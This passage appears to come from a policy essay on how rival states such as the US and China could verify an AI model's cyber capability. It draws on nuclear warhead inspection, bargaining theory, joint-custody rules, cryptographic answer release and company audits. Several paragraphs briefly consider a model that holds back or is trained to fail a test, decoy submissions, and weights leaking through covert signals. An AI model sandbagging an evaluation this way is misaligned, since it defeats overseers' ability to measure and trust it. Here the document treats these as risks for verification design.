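### Red and green lights for warheads

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector wants to know that a container holds a real warhead. Measuring its radiation would help, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead works. Scientists proposed an information barrier, a sealed system in which a detector measures the object and a computer compares the result with agreed limits, then shows the inspector only a green or red light.

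American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. It measured a plutonium component of a weapon and used lights to show whether the component had each of six agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists jointly designed and built a simpler barrier around a gamma-ray detector.

Engineers had to design a warhead inspection device that both the host and the inspector would trust. The host worries that the device might store or transmit the secret measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green for a fake. Measures that reassure one tend to alarm the other. The inspector would like to take the device home and examine it, but the host won't let anything leave that has been near a warhead. The host would like to check the device alone before use, but the inspector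 can't accept that.

Part of the solution is for both sides to design the device together and build many identical copies. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and takes others home to pull apart. This works well because the copies are cheap and simple enough to understand completely. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II (*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, 2019). A chip made in the 1970s is unlikely to contain a trap for a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, so inspectors can check its layout, whereas an H100 AI chip has 80 billion.

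### Proving a warhead genuine without measuring it

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. Their protocol, described in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), compares a warhead with a template, another warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector could choose the template at random from a deployed missile.

The host shines a beam of neutrons through each object onto an array of detectors behind it. Let *T* be the number of neutrons that a detector at a given spot should count behind the template. The pattern of *T* across the array is a kind of X-ray picture, and it is secret. Before the inspection, the host privately gives each detector a starting count of *N* − *T*, where *N* is a number that both sides know. After the exposure, a detector behind a genuine warhead should read

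(*N* − *T*) + *T* = *N*.

The inspector sees the same expected count everywhere, whatever the warhead looks like. Neutron counts vary randomly, but this variation reveals nothing about the warhead if the starting counts vary in the same natural way, because the total then varies exactly like any count that averages *N*. A dummy that lets through *D* neutrons instead of *T* gives *N* − *T* + *D*, and the inspector sees the difference from *N*.

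The host could try to hide a dummy by giving the detectors behind it starting counts of *N* − *D*. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object under test. If the sets are different, each ends up behind the wrong object half the time, and both pictures show the mismatch. A host who cheats this way goes unnoticed with probability 1/2 in one round and 1/2ⁿ in *n* rounds, or about one in a thousand after ten.

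The detectors can work without electronics, using tiny droplets of liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. The inspector only has to count the bubbles. Because no computer ever holds the secret picture, a hidden program can't steal it.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues published a physical test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads, and compared them with neutrons and bubble detectors. They could tell matching arrangements from different ones without revealing the pattern.

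No arms control treaty has used either an information barrier or the zero-knowledge method to confirm that a warhead is genuine. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on barriers together from 1996 to 2002, but never put the results into use. The radiation measurements that treaties did allow were much cruder. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors measured neutrons from Soviet missile canisters to tell permitted SS-25 missiles from banned SS-20s. Under the START treaties, inspectors could use neutron detectors to check that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. Both sides could accept these checks because such simple measurements revealed very little about warhead design.

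### Where a model differs from a warhead

The neutron method shows that two objects match, and for AI models a hash already does this with very little computation. But the asking state wants to know what the model can do, and measuring that requires running it. The chips it runs on are far too complicated to check the way an inspector could check a 6502 processor.

Choosing the template at random also has no good equivalent. Warheads sit on missiles that inspectors can visit and count, so an inspector who picks one can be fairly sure it is real. The asking state can't pick a model at random from its rival's military servers, because it doesn't know where all the servers are and the rival can make another copy whenever it likes. Usually only the host has something to hide in a warhead inspection, but in the cyber test the inspector's range is also secret, so both states need the protection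 that a barrier gives the host.

The biggest difference is how much harm a leak would do. A country that obtained a detailed picture of a rival's warhead would learn something about its design, but would still need plutonium, factories and years of work to build one. If it obtained a model's weights, it could run the model as well as the owner does.

A full set of weights is hard to smuggle out through a slow signal. A hidden signal that sent one bit a second, such as a flickering light, would take about 250,000 years to transmit the 8 trillion bits of a trillion-parameter model, while a cable carrying a billion bits a second would take a little over two hours. Joint custody of the machine therefore has to stop cables, radio transmitters and disks above all. A slow signal could still leak small secrets. At one bit a second, someone could send a password or the location of a software flaw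 in under two minutes without a guard at the door noticing.

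## Getting rival states to agree on an exchange

Even if two states solved every technical problem in the hypothetical exchange, they might still refuse to take part, because each may do better by keeping its rival uncertain. Political scientists have studied this reluctance for decades, mostly in war and arms control. Their work helps predict which states would agree to a test and what rules they would want.

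### Why a state's own word is worth little

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and determination, and can gain by misrepresenting them. A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, applies this to the cyber test.

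Suppose the asking state and the answering state dispute something worth 100, and a conflict would cost each of them 10. With a strong cyber model, the answering state would win 60% of the time, so fighting would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to it. With a weak model, it would win 30% of the time, so fighting would be worth 20. The asking state can avoid a conflict by offering the answering state at least as much as it would expect to get from fighting. An answering state with a weak model would rather get 50 than 20, so it will claim to have a strong one. The asking state will ignore the claim, because a state with a strong model would say the same thing.

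The asking state then has to gamble. If it offers 50, the rival accepts whatever its strength, and the asking state keeps 50. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the rival is weak, but a strong rival fights, which leaves the asking state with 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 on average. If *q* is the chance that the rival is strong, the low offer is worth

80(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 80 − 50*q*,

which is more than 50 whenever *q* is below 0.6. At even odds, the asking state makes the low offer and the two states fight half the time, although a conflict always leaves them with 20 less between them than a deal would.

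With a reliable "yes" or "no", the asking state would no longer have to gamble. It would offer 50 after a "yes" and 20 after a "no", and neither state would fight. If the rival was equally likely to be strong or weak, the asking state's average result would rise from 55 to 65. The answering state would gain nothing, because a strong one gets 50 either way and a weak one gets 20. If the asking state had started out 70% sure that its rival was strong, it would have offered 50 to be safe, so a weak rival would lose 30 by taking the test. Real bargaining is less one-sided, since the answering state can make demands too, but the asking state will probably have to offer something in return for its answer, most obviously a chance for the rival to test the asking state's own model.

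### Inspections that expose the host

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors must see enough to know that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that they threaten its security. If *a* is the least that inspectors must see to be reassured, and *b* is the most that the host can safely show them, a deal is possible only if

*a* ≤ *b*.

Coe and Vaynman think *a* is usually larger. They find evidence of this in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. By their count, those rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

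A narrow, verified answer is meant to lower *a*. This works fairly well for the submitted model, since the asking state can learn whether the model passes without seeing the weights or the methods. It doesn't work for models the rival may be hiding. To rule those out, inspectors would need a full account of the rival's data centres, which could also be used to choose targets for an attack.

Even talks can look like intelligence gathering. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued AI safety talks with China because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have a reason to share less.

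### When to reveal a secret weapon

Brendan Green and Austin Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) examines when a state should reveal a secret capability. A hidden capability can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, but a rival who learns of it may find a way to counter it. Revealing it therefore makes most sense when the rival can't counter it easily, or when the owner has other means of doing the same thing.

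A single software flaw is unsafe to reveal by this standard, because the rival can fix it within days. A model that finds new flaws on request is much safer to reveal. The rival learns from the exchange that the ability exists but not which flaw the model would use next, and the rival would need years to strengthen all its networks.

### Who would want to answer

A state that wants to deter its rival has the most to gain from a test. It wants to prove that its model has a capability, which is hard to fake, and the exchange hides how the model succeeded. But a test in an enclave can measure only the state's strength, not its willingness to use the model, and Fearon's argument covers both.

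A state that wants to reassure its rival has a harder task, because a "no" could come from a model that held back or from a decoy. To make that answer believable, the state would have to let the rival train the model before the test and probably let inspectors into its data centres, which would raise Coe and Vaynman's problem again.

Some states would rather keep their rivals uncertain about their capabilities. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to keep believing that he might have banned weapons, even while he was trying to convince the United Nations that he had none. A state in that position would refuse any test whose result both audiences could see.

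If strong states can easily prove their strength, a rival may conclude that a state that refuses the test is weak. But a strong state planning a surprise attack would also refuse, as would an honest state that distrusted the enclave. While enclaves remain easy to attack, a state can plausibly blame the hardware for its refusal. Better hardware would remove that excuse, so a state that relies on ambiguity has a reason to prevent improvements.

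An article in War on the Rocks examines when two rivals would both want early warning of each other's progress. It considers a demanding agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance. Both might gain if they expect AI development to continue, if neither thinks a small, temporary lead would bring a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would harm them more than secrecy would help them. The bargain fails if a state believes a large enough lead would be decisive, because it would then want to hide its progress until the lead was secure. The same conditions probably apply to the cyber test.

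### Rules without an overseer

If the two states want to trade answers, with each testing the other's model on its own range, they need rules for the exchange, which no higher authority will enforce. The table shows what each rule prevents and whom the states still have to trust.

| Rule | What it prevents | Whom the states still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Each state writes its own secret part, they write the shared program together, and both approve the whole package | A hidden function that serves one side | Their own engineers |
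| Either state can stop a run, but only both together can start one or change the program | One state switching off the protections | Nobody, but either state can block everything |
| Both answers come out at the same moment | A state leaving once it has learned what it wanted | The shared program, or the holder of a spare key |
| The program counts every question against a fixed budget | A slow reconstruction of the secret | The shared log |
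| Both states keep a copy of the log | One state rewriting the record | Their own archives |
| A joint commission hears complaints | A quarrel that ends the exchange | The other government's good faith |
| The states agree beforehand what follows a "yes" | Panic or retaliation | Both countries' leaders |

Most of these rules avoid the recursive oversight problem by having each state watch the other, which both already want to do. The remaining problem is mostly whether each state can trust its own people. An engineer secretly working for the rival could approve a doctored program, but governments know this kind of problem well and can have several separate teams review the same code.

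In the pilots, each side reviewed the other's code before a run. Two states could do the same, but too many chances to veto would make the exchange unworkable. Suppose either state can object at five points, and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting at any one of them. The exchange goes ahead with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The states would do better to approve everything once and let that approval cover the whole budget of questions.

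Nobody can remove the power to stop a run, because whoever houses the machine can cut the electricity. If the two states guard the machine jointly, their guards can see who cut the power, but a host country could still cause a blackout from outside. The rules can remove the host's reason to do this. If every run follows a fixed schedule, the host can't tell how a test is going, so it can't stop only the runs whose results it expects to dislike. A stop should also cancel both answers, and the state that caused it should lose one question from its budget.

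The log records the commitments, the approvals, the stops and the number of questions used, but none of the secrets. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

Changing an old entry in the log would change every fingerprint after it, and neither state can forge an entry alone because each one carries both states' signatures. A state could still hide the latest entries to regain a question it had already used, so the program should ask both states for their copies before each run and use the longer valid one.

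### Making both answers arrive together

When two states trade answers by sending messages, whichever one is due to send the last message that matters already has its own answer and can leave without sending that message. Reordering the messages doesn't solve this, and cryptographers have known since the 1980s that two parties can't fully prevent it on their own.

Two states can reduce the damage from one leaving early by trading in small pieces. Suppose each holds the other's answer locked with a 128-bit key, and they send each other the keys one bit at a time. A state that leaves early is at most one bit ahead, so its rival has at most twice as many keys left to try. This works if the two have similar computing power. But if one state can search 2⁷⁰ keys and the other only 2⁶⁰, the stronger state can leave when 70 bits remain and find the rest. The weaker state would then have to search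 at least a thousand times more keys than it can.

It is simpler to have a single program hold both answers and release them together. The two delegations could sit in separate booths at the jointly guarded site and see their answers at the same time, though each should see only the answer about its rival's model. The program has to run on hardware that neither state controls alone, or one of them could block the other's screen.

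A third party could help here without learning any secrets. The program would encrypt each answer so that only its recipient could read it, and then lock both inside an outer layer with one more key. It would split that key into three shares so that any two could rebuild it. For example, if the key is 7, the program picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line

*y* = 7 + 4*x*.

The asking state gets the point at *x* = 1, which is 11, the answering state gets the one at *x* = 2, which is 15, and a neutral country gets the one at *x* = 3, which is 19. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the 7. One point fits a line through any key at all, so it reveals nothing. (Real systems use remainders here too.)

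Normally the two states would swap shares and open their answers. If one took the other's share and left, the other could ask the neutral country to help open its answer. The neutral country could cheat by secretly helping one state open its answer early and refusing to help the other, but the victim would miss only one round of answers. An inspectorate that held the weights and the range could lose both. A third party is therefore most useful when the states entrust it with as little as possible, and they could reduce its power further by dividing its share among several countries.

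### Disputes and unwelcome answers

The asking state may suspect that it received a false "no". The United States and the Soviet Union could raise such suspicions about their missile treaties in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in 1972 for private talks about compliance, but the commission could not settle them. In 1983 the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk and concluded that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union denied this until 1989.

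The cyber exchange would have better evidence for resolving disputes, because the commitments fix the exact files. A commission could order a second run with the same weights and range, but should do so only when a state names a specific fault, such as a broken part of the range. For a model near the pass mark, a second run often gives a different result by chance, so a state free to demand reruns could repeat the test until it got the result it wanted.

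Rival states will find it harder to agree on what should follow from an answer than on the procedure for getting one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation. It doesn't specify what response would deter cheating, or how the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules at home. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She argues that restraint makes sense for a state only if it is confident that the other is also restrained.

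In the hypothetical exchange, a "yes" breaks no rule, because neither state has promised not to build such a model. If the states penalized a "yes", the answering state would have more reason to submit a decoy or train its model to fail, and a "no" would be even weaker evidence. For a first exchange, the states would do better to agree only on private consultations after a "yes", and perhaps a period in which neither publishes the result. A treaty that limited such models would need penalties and much stronger checks.

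### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have the leading models between them, so they are the obvious pair for such an exchange. In 2026 they began to talk about AI more regularly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced a dialogue as an outcome of the leaders' May summit in Beijing, but the United States issued no matching statement.

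The US and Chinese governments both announced an agreement from the September summit in Washington. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that the two would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House described much the same agreement but called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

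The channel is meant for emergencies such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that before it can work, each government needs a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents, and the two must agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the channel was still not running in mid-November. Communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

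The plans for November came closer to model testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. They would share testing methods, whereas the hypothetical exchange shares a result. Sharing methods would still be a useful start, because two states can't draft a question together until they agree on what makes a good test.

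Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) doesn't say what the guardrails are, so it's weak evidence of any further agreement. None of these accounts describes a working session of the dialogue or a test of either side's models.

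A rival can't check the military pledge from outside, because it can't tell whether a person or a program approved a strike. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons will face severe political obstacles. It describes data centres as more promising, and suggests installing simple verification hardware in them and building one centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing either side's data.

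Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks, because each would have more confidence that the other was keeping its promises. They draw on earlier cooperation between the two countries, examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The cyber test would probably need all three: people from both states to guard the machine, commitments and signed reports, and hardware that neither state has doctored.

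The paper concludes that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and talks with the authorities and the companies. It also calls for the two countries to develop verification methods in ways that both can trust, because neither state would rely on a device designed only by the other's engineers. Interest in China extends beyond the paper. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from a Tsinghua University research centre, argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

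### The case that little more is possible

Chris McGuire, a former official on the American National Security Council, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly argues that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if it would be left permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

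Events since the summer support the sceptics. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's output. China called the accusation groundless. The United States also tightened restrictions on AI chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

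A verified answer might also fail to change anyone's mind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this to anxiety over China's other advantages, many of which she thinks people misunderstand. If public scores haven't reassured Washington, a verified "no" about one Chinese model might not either. The comparison isn't exact, because public benchmarks cover only the models that companies release, and part of the American worry is about a secret one.

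In the hypothetical exchange, the answering state owns its model, but American companies own the leading American models. Washington would also need legal authority, or the companies' consent, to put their weights in a machine for a rival's test. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves such obstacles out of its analysis but warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become constraints before technical ones do. China's regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but the rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing presence inside laboratories. The Chinese tester in an exchange would almost certainly be a state body.

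The sceptics are probably right about the next year or two, but preparation can still be useful. McGuire himself thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of what nuclear treaties can teach AI negotiators, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with authorities and precedents that let states close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The two governments could start with a rehearsal, running a public model against a public range under the full set of rules. They would find out whether their engineers can agree on a program, keep a common log and release two answers together, without revealing either side's secrets.

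### How rival companies handle it

Competing companies face a milder version of this problem and have made more progress than states. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Early in 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a binding agreement to do more, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the proposed terms, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, each company would have API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

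These terms suit companies that can sue each other, but the promise not to keep data would be worthless between rival states. The terms also exclude unreleased models, which are the ones rivals worry about most. Even so, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the two companies as having "nearly agreed". If two American companies found it hard to settle terms for testing products that anyone can buy, states should expect much longer negotiations over secret models.

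Companies also argue with outside evaluators about who controls the findings. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed independent evaluators working inside their offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that in early October the companies were still seeking strict control over what those evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and the two sides discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once and having staff watch them at work.

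Much of that argument arises because evaluators write their reports in prose, and the facts that show how risky a model is can overlap with trade secrets. If two states agree before the test that the result will be only "yes" or "no", they have no report to edit. They also lose the explanation a report could provide, which matters if the answer is a surprise.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including models that it uses only internally. At the top level, they can rule out deception serious enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues place the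 best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

A rival state would want something close to level 4, since deception is its main worry. The cyber exchange would reach that standard for one narrow claim, that a particular file produced a particular result on the agreed test, and only if the hardware remained secure. The asking state would be nearer to level 1 on whether the file was the owner's best model, and would largely have to take the owner's word.

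The auditors need checking too. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Within one country, the government would then be the final overseer. The United States and China have no common authority to fill that role, so each would have to decide for itself whether to accept the other's inspectors.
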